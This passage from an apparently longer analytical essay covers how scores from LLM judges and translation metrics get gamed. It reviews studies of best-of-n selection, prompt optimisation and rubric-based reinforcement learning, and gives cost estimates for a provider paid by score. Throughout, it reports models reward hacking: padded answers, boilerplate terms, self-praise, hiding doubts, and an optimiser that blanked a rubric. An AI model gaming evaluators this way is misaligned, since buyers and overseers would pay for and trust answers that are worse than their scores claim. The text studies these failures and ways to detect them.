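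Wang and Huang also propose predicting which qualities a system will overdo with an index that divides the system's weight on a quality by the buyer's. They state that an evaluated quality with an index above 1 receives more effort than it should, but this is not always true. Suppose three qualities are equally important, with square-root returns as before and half the weight on the score. If the score counts the first quality at twice its true weight, the second at ten times and the third not at all, the indices are 1.5, 5.5 and 0.5. The first quality then gets about 7% of the effort instead of its fair share of a third, because the second gets almost all the rest. A buyer could still use the index to compare one quality with another, but not to test whether a single quality gets too much effort.

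Their second proposition concerns systems that use tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If half of all pairs interact, 10 tools bring at least 33 qualities and 100 tools at least 2,575. An evaluator who checks three qualities per tool covers about 90% of the minimum with 10 tools and 12% with 100. The proof shows that coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. The further claim that the harm grows without limit does not follow, since many unchecked interactions may matter very little.

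Wang and Huang end the paper with what they label as conjectures. They suspect that past some threshold of capability, a system starts spending effort on making its output harder to evaluate, in addition to working around the evaluator's blind spots. Past that threshold, a more capable system could give the buyer a worse result. The argument also assumes that evaluators cover less as systems become more capable, and it includes a step that Wang and Huang have not verified in general. For a buyer of text, the threshold would be the point where a provider earns more by making reports too long and intricate for the judge to follow than by improving them.

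### Rare errors and extreme scores

The multitask model explains where effort goes. A different line of work studies selection. If a buyer or provider keeps only the highest-scoring texts, how good are they? In El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, the setup is

score = quality + error

where the error is unrelated to the quality. They prove that the answer depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how often very large errors occur.

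Suppose the quality of answers is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a judge scores them all perfectly except for one in a thousand, which happens to contain a phrase that makes the judge add 20 points.

| Share of answers kept | Average quality |
|---|---|
| All | 5.0 |
| Top 10% | 9.5 |
| Top 3% | 9.7 |
| Top 1% | 9.5 |
| Top 0.2% | 7.5 |
| Top 0.1% | 5.0 |

The correlation between score and quality is 0.98, which most buyers would consider excellent. Selecting the highest-scoring answers works well down to the top 3%. With stricter cutoffs, answers that the judge scored too highly make up a growing share of the selection. At the top 0.1% they make up all of it, and the selection is no better than a random one.

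El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the score higher eventually becomes useless, from a strong one, under which it becomes harmful. If quality and error both follow a normal distribution, the law is very weak, and the correlation between score and quality among the top answers fades extremely slowly. If quality has an upper limit and the error has an exponential tail, which thins out more slowly than a normal one, average quality rises to a plateau and stays there.

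Harm appears when the metric's error follows a power law, under which huge errors are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. As selection gets stricter, average quality then rises, peaks and falls back to the level of unselected text. This happens because, under a power law, the larger the error needed to pass a threshold, the further past it the error tends to land. A poor answer needs a larger error than a good one to reach the top group, so it tends to score higher once there, and quality within the group falls as scores rise.

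The two researchers also give a rough limit on how selective it is safe to be. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.9, keeping fewer than about half the candidates may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is 14%, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are cautious, since the limit for the judge in the table would be 22%, but quality kept improving down to 3%.

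The assumption that errors are unrelated to quality fits gaming poorly, because a provider gains most by padding answers it expects would otherwise lose. The largest errors may therefore fall on the worst text. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the error has its thickest tail where quality is lowest, selecting for high scores can lower average quality without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of quality.

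Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine two other cases in which error and quality are linked. When both are normally distributed and quality varies more than error, the link makes little difference. Quality keeps rising with the score even as the correlation among the top answers fades, a pattern they call benign. They use "strong" only for cases where quality falls to its minimum, so a return to the average of unselected text counts as weak.

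In their other case, the error follows a power law and tends to be large when quality is low. Average quality falls to zero as the score rises, and it falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, the reverse of what the earlier results suggest. If the smallest possible error is 1, average quality above a score of 10 is around 0.01 with a fairly thick tail and around 0.001 with a thinner one, because with the thinner tail here only exceptionally bad answers produce errors that large. So a buyer who knows that extreme errors are rare still needs to know which answers tend to get them.

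A small validation sample will probably miss a rare flaw in the judge. If one answer in a thousand fools the judge, a sample of 160 answers, the number in MT-Bench, has an 85% chance of containing none of them. A provider who finds a phrase that fools the judge can add it to every answer.

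## Selecting outputs and prompts by their score

A provider can profit from a judge's flaws without knowing what they are. It can generate several drafts of each answer, score them all with the buyer's evaluator and submit the highest-scoring one. This is called best-of-n selection, where n is the number of drafts. It doesn't change the model and requires only access to the evaluator or a good imitation.

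In the 10-cent example, a provider who can run the buyer's test can keep drafting until an answer passes. Every submitted answer then earns 10 cents, whichever model wrote it. The cheap model is then 3 cents more profitable at any price, as it was with the buyer who leaves after the first pass.

The harm to the buyer depends on what the test misses. Suppose that 60% of the cheap model's passing answers are correct, compared with 90% of the target's. Redrafting raises the share of correct answers from the cheap model from 30% to 60% by removing the faults that the test can catch. But the buyer now pays 10 cents an answer for code that is correct 60% of the time, whereas an honest provider using the target without redrafting would have charged an average of 8 cents for code that is correct 72% of the time.

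The cost of running the evaluator limits how many drafts are worth writing. For the hospital, 100,000 summaries from GPT-6 Luna cost $65. Scoring them with a judge that also runs on Luna costs about $45, since the judge has to read each note as well as the summary. Writing and scoring eleven drafts of every summary would cost $1,210, still less than the $1,300 for single drafts from GPT-6 Sol. If the judge ran on Sol, scoring one set of drafts would cost $900, and the reseller would lose money by writing even two drafts of each summary, unless it found a cheaper judge that gave similar scores.

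### Quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of best-of-n selection in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Having people rate enough selected answers would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality and called them gold scores. The evaluators were smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, trained on the larger model's choices.

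The paper measures the strength of selection by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it compares the submitted answers with the model's ordinary answers:

distance = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula uses the natural logarithm. If a draft scores higher than a share u of everything the model might write, selection makes it n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as common among submitted answers as among ordinary drafts. The distance is the average logarithm of that factor over the submitted answers. The n contributes log n, and uⁿ⁻¹ contributes n − 1 times the average of log u. That average is −1/n among submitted answers.

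With 16 drafts, the distance is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84. Each further doubling of n adds about 0.7, so a distance of 10 takes about 60,000 drafts.

If d is the square root of the distance, the average gold score of the selected answers follows

gold score = d(α − βd)

where zero is the average without selection. The number α describes how much the first steps of selection help, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. The score peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, 16 drafts give a gain of 0.90, about 150 drafts give the maximum of 1, and 60,000 drafts give 0.66. The evaluator's own score keeps climbing throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

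Larger evaluators had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. But an evaluator trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using a larger model to write the answers barely changed the gap between evaluator and gold scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derived a similar rise and fall from rare, very large errors. The 2022 paper attributes the pattern mostly to texts unlike any in the evaluator's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the evaluator may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The experiments used GPT-3 family models, which the paper describes as too weak to actively manipulate an evaluator, so the curve may not hold for current models.

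### Choosing translations with a metric

Machine translation has the longest record of selecting text by score, because its researchers have several automatic metrics and regularly compare them with human ratings. BLEU counts the words, and chrF the short runs of characters, that a translation shares with a human reference. COMET and BLEURT are neural networks trained to predict human ratings.

A translation system has no human reference while it is working. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, the system generates a pool of candidate translations, scores each one against the pool instead of a reference, and keeps the one with the highest average score. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues did this with 20 candidates per sentence in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (2025). The table gives their English-to-Chinese results; higher scores are better.

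| Metric used to choose | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 72.89 | 44.46 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 40.21 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 39.14 | 38.91 |

Selecting outputs with a neural metric raised that metric's score and lowered the other three. An increase of more than one COMET point normally means people would prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think that figure is too high here, because selection changes the relationship between COMET and everything else. Selecting with COMET raised the COMET score by almost two points even for translations whose chrF score had not changed.

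The result was the same with LLM judges. When Prometheus 2, a judge with 7 billion parameters, picked the Chinese-to-English translations, the average score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

The gains are bigger with a larger pool. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) chose from 256 candidates per sentence when translating English to German. Selection with COMET raised COMET by 8.0 points and lowered BLEU by 0.5. Selection with BLEURT raised BLEURT by 7.4 and lowered BLEU by 1.4. In one of their examples, an English sentence about a committee postponing a meeting, ordinary decoding produced the same normal German phrasing as the reference. Selection with chrF produced a version with the odd verb "postponieren", copied from "postpone", which raised the chrF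 score from 52.8 to 54.2 but lowered the COMET score from 77.3 to 76.3.

A lower BLEU score does not prove that a translation is worse, since a good translation may share few words with the reference. In both studies, selection with COMET also raised scores on most of the other neural metrics. But neural metrics have similar designs and training data, so their agreement is weak evidence too. Pombal's group found that selection with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though by less than selection with COMET did. They saw the same kind of distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings. A buyer who checks one metric against a closely related one may therefore wrongly conclude that quality has improved.

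### When people rank the same systems

The 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT25) ranked systems first by metrics and then by human raters. For most languages, the metric ranking averaged five scores, two of them from GEMBA, a method that uses an LLM as a judge. Before the human results were available, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the metric ranking might favor systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations. The organisers had included GEMBA partly to reduce this bias, but some entrants had already used it as a training reward.

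The metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, first in all but one language pair. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human raters ranked it second for English to Czech, fifth for English to Icelandic, and between eighth and twelfth for English to Japanese, in a group too close to separate. The raters placed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the metrics ranked lower, in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs.

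For English to Egyptian Arabic, raters gave 3.2 points out of 100 to the system that ranked first on the metrics and 77.0 to GPT-4.1, which ranked tenth. Gaming is probably not the main reason for this gap. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mistake that metrics can easily miss, and several systems that nobody had tuned to the metrics did just as badly.

Shy-hunyuan-MT used metrics in training, which goes further than selecting among finished translations. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this may be why humans ranked it lower. They saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training or to choose among candidates. The results support the warning about selection, but they don't measure its effect separately from that of training.

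Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good translator. It was the best of the smaller open systems in ten language pairs, so a buyer using the metrics would have overpaid for good translations. Its training used evaluators similar to the contest's, but not identical. It trained with GEMBA running on DeepSeek V3 and a larger version of one of the contest's metrics, while the contest ran GEMBA on GPT-4.1 and Command A. A buyer may therefore gain little by keeping the exact judge secret if providers can train on a similar one.

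### Choosing programs with a judge

The gap is easier to measure in code, because hidden tests can show whether the selected program works. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, write 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems. The same model then judged the programs without running them or seeing a correct solution.

With one program per problem, the judge accepted about 47% of the programs, and 27% passed the hidden tests. When the judge picked the best of 16, its acceptance rate rose to about 88%, but only 29% of the chosen programs passed. A buyer paying for each accepted program would have paid nearly twice as much for almost the same number of working programs.

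A larger judge from the same family, with 8 billion parameters, reduced the gap between acceptance and correctness from 59 to 38 percentage points. The wording of the judge's instructions also mattered a great deal. Judges from the Llama and Mistral families rejected too many programs under strict instructions and accepted far too many of the same programs under lenient ones.

Current models can fail in the same way. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, used Claude Sonnet 5 to write programs and Claude Opus 4.8 to judge them. The judge used G-Eval, a method from the open-source package DeepEval, set up as the documentation recommends. Half of each program's score came from the judge and half from tests that the search could use.

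The search generated eight programs at a time and kept the two with the highest scores as the starting point for the next eight. Twelve rounds produced 96 programs. A second set of tests, which had no influence on the search, checked whether the programs were correct. Gozel counted a program as diverged if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed these held-out tests. He ran the main experiment twice on each of four small Python tasks.

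One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In the two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs diverged, and scores in the last round averaged 0.97 and 0.96. The winning program also merged intervals that do not touch, turning 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4, but it handled every case in the visible tests correctly. The judge described what the faulty line did and praised it as a correct treatment of touching intervals.

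On a second task, reading written durations, 37 programs diverged in one run and 41 in the other, but both runs ended with correct code. On the other two tasks, the generator wrote correct programs from the start, so there was nothing to exploit.

The search may have contributed little to the interval error. The gap appeared in the first round, and the 96 programs passed an average of 68% of the held-out checks in one run and 67% in the other, almost the same as the 66.7% in the final rounds. The generator seems to have misinterpreted the task from the beginning, and the judge misinterpreted it too. Gozel ran no comparison in which programs survived at random, so the share of the failures that selection caused is unknown, but a buyer who pays by score would pay the same amount whatever that share is.

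The choice of judge made a large difference, however. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, only 4 of 96 interval programs diverged, and the run ended with correct code. When Gozel asked each judge to solve the task three times, Haiku, the cheaper model, succeeded every time and Opus succeeded once. A stricter setting that reduced the Opus judge's score to pass or fail did not prevent divergence.

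### Making the judge answer first

Zhou and Gozel both tested a remedy called commit-first judging. The judge solves the problem itself and commits to an answer before comparing it with the provider's. It accepts the provider's answer only if the two match.

The remedy addresses a weakness in how judges assess answers. Zhou gave a judge wrong answers to school mathematics problems, written by a model trained to win that judge's approval. The judge accepted 71.9% of them when it was told to work out the solution independently but could see the wrong answer. When it had to write down its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%, even though the wrong answer was still visible. Without that step, its reasoning had evidently followed the answer it was shown.

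Zhou also proves a limit on how often such a judge can be wrong. If the judge chooses its answer independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. So

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − share of those problems the judge solves

The judge solved 93% of the mathematics problems, which gives a ceiling of 7%. A judge that could solve none of them would have a ceiling of 100%, which gives no protection. In the test with 16 programs per problem, committing first reduced the larger judge's gap from 38 to 23 percentage points. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

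Gozel's experiments gave the same mixed result. On the interval task, the number of diverged programs fell to zero in both runs, from 90 and 93. On the duration task, it rose from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. The judge's own program for reading durations accepted badly formed input, so it approved programs with the same fault. One run ended with an average score of 0.99 while the programs passed only two-thirds of the held-out checks.

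The judge's program also passed two-thirds of the checks, and Gozel takes the match as a sign that the search had settled on the judge's mistake. The match is weak evidence by itself because the duration task had only three held-out checks, so any program that failed exactly one would get the same result. The other run ended at 96%, above the judge's level.

The success on the interval task may also have involved luck. The judge commits to one solution per run, and Opus solved this task in only one of three attempts. If that were its true success rate, it would get two runs out of two right only one time in nine. Three attempts are too few to estimate the rate well, but a buyer could make more. The three attempts at each of the four tasks cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for Haiku. The buyer would also need held-out checks to mark the judge's answers.

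The evidence is thin in other ways. Gozel used four small tasks, one generator and judges from a single model family, and ran several of the control conditions only once. All four tasks failed a suitability rule that Gozel had set before the experiment. One was too easy for the generator, and the other three had too few held-out checks to measure a gap finely. Gozel reported the results anyway and described the rule as a design error. Two of the held-out checks tested things that the task descriptions never asked for, but removing them did not change any count of diverged programs. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, so has a commercial interest in finding faults in them.

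Gozel surveyed eight widely used evaluation frameworks and found 24 ready-made judge configurations that could have used commit-first judging, but none did. Nine of these configurations told the judge to reason step by step while looking at the candidate answer, the approach that accepted 71.9% of wrong answers in Zhou's test. Gozel traced all nine to one prompt through a copied typing error.

The method is simplest to apply when answers can match exactly, as numbers can. Two good summaries of the same medical note will differ in almost every sentence, and Zhou leaves extending the method to such open-ended text for future work.

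### Searching for a better prompt

Best-of-n selection adds to the cost of every answer, whereas a provider can find a high-scoring prompt once and use it indefinitely. Adding 200 tokens of instructions to every request would cost the hospital's reseller $2 a month on Luna. Programs called prompt optimisers automate the search. A language model reads a sample of answers and their scores, then rewrites the instructions. The program tries the new version and keeps it if the average score rises.

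*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such optimisers on contract and code reviews. In one case, an LLM judge compared a system's explanations of contract problems with a human reviewer's. The judge weighted certain standard terms heavily, and the optimiser produced an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the system was no better at finding the problems.

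The numbers are rough and come from practice, without a controlled experiment. The test sets used to grade explanations had at most 19 cases each. A set would need at least 65 cases to give both 23.1% and 80.0%, so the two figures probably come from different sets. The rise is still far larger than the one-case difference Wahi usually saw when repeating a test unchanged.

An optimiser can also exploit faults in the software around a judge. Wahi used another optimiser to improve a judge's instructions, so that its 1-to-5 ratings of code would come closer to a set of reference ratings. One new version replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for everything. The average error against the reference ratings fell from 0.96 with the original instructions to 0.92, and the optimiser chose the version with the placeholder.

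Controlled tests show that prompt search can raise a score while lowering quality. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran the prompt optimiser GEPA in three settings with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then criticise its own links. An LLM judge scored the chain after reading the criticism, so admitting a doubtful link could lower the score. Optimised prompts instructed the model to insist that every link was valid. Across the three settings, optimisation generally raised the flawed score and lowered a separate measure of what the researchers wanted.

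The prompts described these tricks in plain language. When another language model removed the lines describing them, the flawed score fell and the true measure rose. Developers can repair their own systems this way, but a provider paid by score has no reason to delete the lines, and the buyer usually doesn't see them.

Reinforcement learning on the same scores also needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model as prompt search before it stopped improving. However, Biddulph and Carroll's main results on reward come from runs in which they explicitly told the optimiser to look for exploits. Those runs are closer to a provider who sets out to game the metric than to one who only wants better scores.

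## Training a model to raise its score

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, unlike best-of-n selection and prompt search. The developer has the model write many answers, scores each one, and adjusts the model's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers use this method for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, and now also for open-ended work such as medical advice, where an LLM judge scores each answer against a rubric. A provider paid by rubric score can train its model the same way, using the buyer's judge to score the answers.

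### From rubric to reward

The judge's marks on the rubric become a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (weight of good features present + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

The hospital's rubric has three points for drugs, two for allergies and one for length. Suppose the hospital adds four points for not stating any diagnosis that is absent from the notes. A short summary that lists the drugs and invents no diagnosis but omits the allergies earns (3 + 1 + 4) / 10 = 0.8.

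A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training then makes answers that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If fifteen of sixteen summaries earn 0.8 and the last one adds "Allergies: reviewed", which the judge wrongly accepts, that summary earns 1.0 and the phrase becomes more common. After thousands of prompts, it may be in every summary. Developers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without anyone noticing the flaw or meaning to exploit it.

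If the contract pays ten cents times the score, revenue is proportional to the training reward, so training the model to raise its score also raises revenue. The provider can do just as well under a contract with a cut-off by using the payment itself as the reward.

Training a model to raise its score is fairly inexpensive. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 16 graphics processors for about a day and a half, which would cost about $1,700 at $3 per processor-hour. Their medical run went through 12,519 prompts five times with sixteen answers each, or about a million calls to the judge. Those calls would cost about $450 with a judge running on GPT-6 Luna. The hospital's reseller saves $1,235 a month by not using Sol, so it would recover the total of about $2,150 within two months, provided the trained model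 costs no more to run than Luna. After that, training adds no extra cost per answer, unlike best-of-n selection.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, which the model never saw during training. In each field they trained the model once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which agrees more closely with stronger models but costs much more to run.

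To check whether the gains were real, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel's marks were not used in training. Because the questions, rubrics and weights were the same, any gap between the panel's score and the original score had to come from the judging.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

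| Field and training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Despite the 83% agreement, roughly a third of the credits GPT-4o-mini gave were wrong before training began, because it wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and the untrained model satisfied only about a quarter of the medical criteria by weight.

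The 65% covers only new credits, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of everything the judge credited at the end was wrong. It rises when the model runs out of real improvements to make. The model also writes new answers at each checkpoint, so a criterion it loses and then regains counts as a new credit. The panel's score for the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini still rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38, then slipped to 0.36. A buyer paying by GPT-4o-mini's score would have received some improvement, but much less than they paid for.

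For the bigger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of rejected credits in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave these models higher scores overall.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They used 1,000 of its 5,000 conversations, and GPT-4.1 graded the responses. The scores below are out of 100.

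| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 400 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then fell. The paper reports that the model lost 25% of its gain, but its published scores imply 19%. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall for best-of-n selection. With the strong judge, the score levelled off near its peak of 31.9.

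The weak judge's score did not reveal this. In every run, the training judge's score peaked at the last checkpoint or the one before it, so a provider watching its expected pay would have kept training long after the answers stopped improving.

The researchers found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubrics' criteria without being shown them. This measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of the score's own peak. A buyer would need the model's token probabilities to calculate it. The provider can calculate it, but would lose money by stopping training at the peak.

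The same measurements showed that putting the rubric in the prompt is an easier way to score well than training. With the rubric, the untrained model satisfied 75% of the medical criteria by weight and 65% of the science criteria, according to the panel. Without the rubric, the model trained with the weak judge never exceeded 38% and 36%. If a hospital publishes one rubric for all its notes, its reseller can therefore get most of the benefit of training by adding that rubric to the prompt. Training matters more when the rubric varies between requests and the provider doesn't see it in advance.

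### Where the judges went wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 explained each case in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into six kinds of error. The hospital examples in this table are invented.

| Error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One of two requirements missing | 33% | The criterion asks for drugs and doses, and the summary gives only the drugs |
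| Too few items on a list | 3% | The criterion asks for four abnormal results, and the summary gives two |
| Content that the judge inferred | 18% | The summary never mentions allergies, and the judge assumes there are none |
| Missing reason or qualification | 17% | The summary records that a doctor stopped a drug but omits why |
| Related idea accepted as the same | 8% | The criterion asks for type 1 diabetes, and the summary has type 2 |
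| Right topic, wrong detail | 21% | The criterion asks for a kidney test result, and the summary mentions that the test took place |

The judges' most common error was accepting a criterion when part of it was missing, even though they had been instructed to reject it in that case. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. As training went on, the models produced more and more of the kinds of trick the judge had accepted from the start, rather than finding new kinds.

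Several of these errors are dangerous for the hospital. A list of drugs without doses is worse for prescribing than its score suggests, and an unstated assumption about allergies could kill a patient.

### Better scores, worse answers

A more accurate judge can't help with qualities that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and compared its final answers with the original model's on 500 questions. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it.

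In the version without a rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

All three panel members gave lower ratings overall, so the result does not depend on one eccentric judge.

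The likely cause is that the rubrics mainly reward what an answer includes. In an analysis of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular style, and only 8.6% was for avoiding something, such as a false statement. A person writing a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but not all the ways it could be wrong, rambling or misleading.

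After training, the answers met 42.5% of the "include this" criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the "avoid this" criteria, down from 51.6%. Safety disclaimers gained most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, although the panel rated the answers slightly less safe. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. In the terms of the multitask model, completeness and padding both raised the score, and almost nothing in the rubric penalized padding.

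The strong judge reduced the damage. The overall rating fell by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with the weak judge. But even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong judge, the trained model's answers won only 37.6% of the comparisons.

This evidence doesn't prove that the balance of the rubrics caused the decline, because the researchers did not train another model on rubrics with heavier penalties. Answer length and "include this" criteria went up together, but something else in the training could have contributed to the decline.

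The finding also gives buyers less reason to rely on HealthBench, even though its physician-written rubric is better balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on avoiding faults. The trained model's score on that rubric rose by almost half, but when the panel judged answers to the same questions without a rubric, the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. The decline was much smaller than on questions like those used in training, but a buyer who paid by the HealthBench score would still have paid more for answers that the panel rated lower.

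### Planting a known flaw

Real judges have many flaws, which makes it hard to tell which one a model has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting one flaw at a time. Their test environment, CHERRL, has two judges, both running on Qwen3.5-27B. One marks answers against the rubric, while the other checks only for a planted feature and adds 0.5 to the reward whenever it finds it.

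The team, led from Tsinghua University, tried four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, a fixed layout, and praise of the answer within the answer. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on questions from HealthBench and separately on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They defined exploitation as beginning when the bonus had made the reward diverge from the ordinary judge's score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They tried twelve sets of thresholds for this definition and used the training step that most often marked the start.

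| Training questions | Planted preference | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
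| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

The last column gives HealthBench scores for the models trained on HealthBench questions and, for the others, scores on IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench.

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio of 1 means good and poor answers were equally likely to have it. Self-praise had a ratio near 0.5, so its odds of appearing in a good answer were about half those for a poor one. Wang and colleagues think this explains the timing. Training reinforces whatever good answers contain, so a feature common in good answers spreads with them until the bonus becomes the main reason it spreads. A feature found mostly in poor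 answers must first overcome the low marks the ordinary judge gives those answers.

Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, and the order isn't perfect. Some features may also have appeared late because the model rarely produced them. The team gives this explanation for two further runs, blessings on VerInstruct and fixed layout on HealthBench, in which the model never exploited the bonus. If the explanation based on odds is right, however, a buyer who validates a judge on past answers is likely to miss the flaws that the model learns to exploit early in training. A judge that favors a feature good answers tend to have will look accurate on those answers.

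Once exploitation began, most features spread quickly through the model's answers, except the fixed layout, which was hard for Qwen3-4B to write. When simply asked for each feature, the model produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Raising the share of answers with the layout from 20% to 30% took about 140 training steps, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. A buyer could use the same simple request to test how easily a provider could fake a feature that raises its judge's score.

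The flaw that took longest to find, a bias towards self-praise, did the most harm. The model trained with a judge that had this bias scored 36.1 on HealthBench, more than eleven points below the model trained with the clean judge and nearly seven below the model with no such training. Training can therefore appear healthy for a few hundred steps and still go wrong in the next hundred.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches a training log for the point where exploitation starts. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. Its best version found all six starting points and was never more than six steps outside the range the thresholds gave. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six, because the change in style is obvious only when a reader compares early answers with late ones. A buyer that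 keeps every answer it has paid for has a similar record.

### How far to trust a panel of models

All of these experiments use models to measure true quality, so the results depend on how well those models judge it. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their models against experts, who had marked answers to 100 medical and 100 science questions on about 3,200 criteria in each field. The agreement score gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria, and 100 is a perfect match.

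| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Panel when unanimous | 80.5 | 80.3 |

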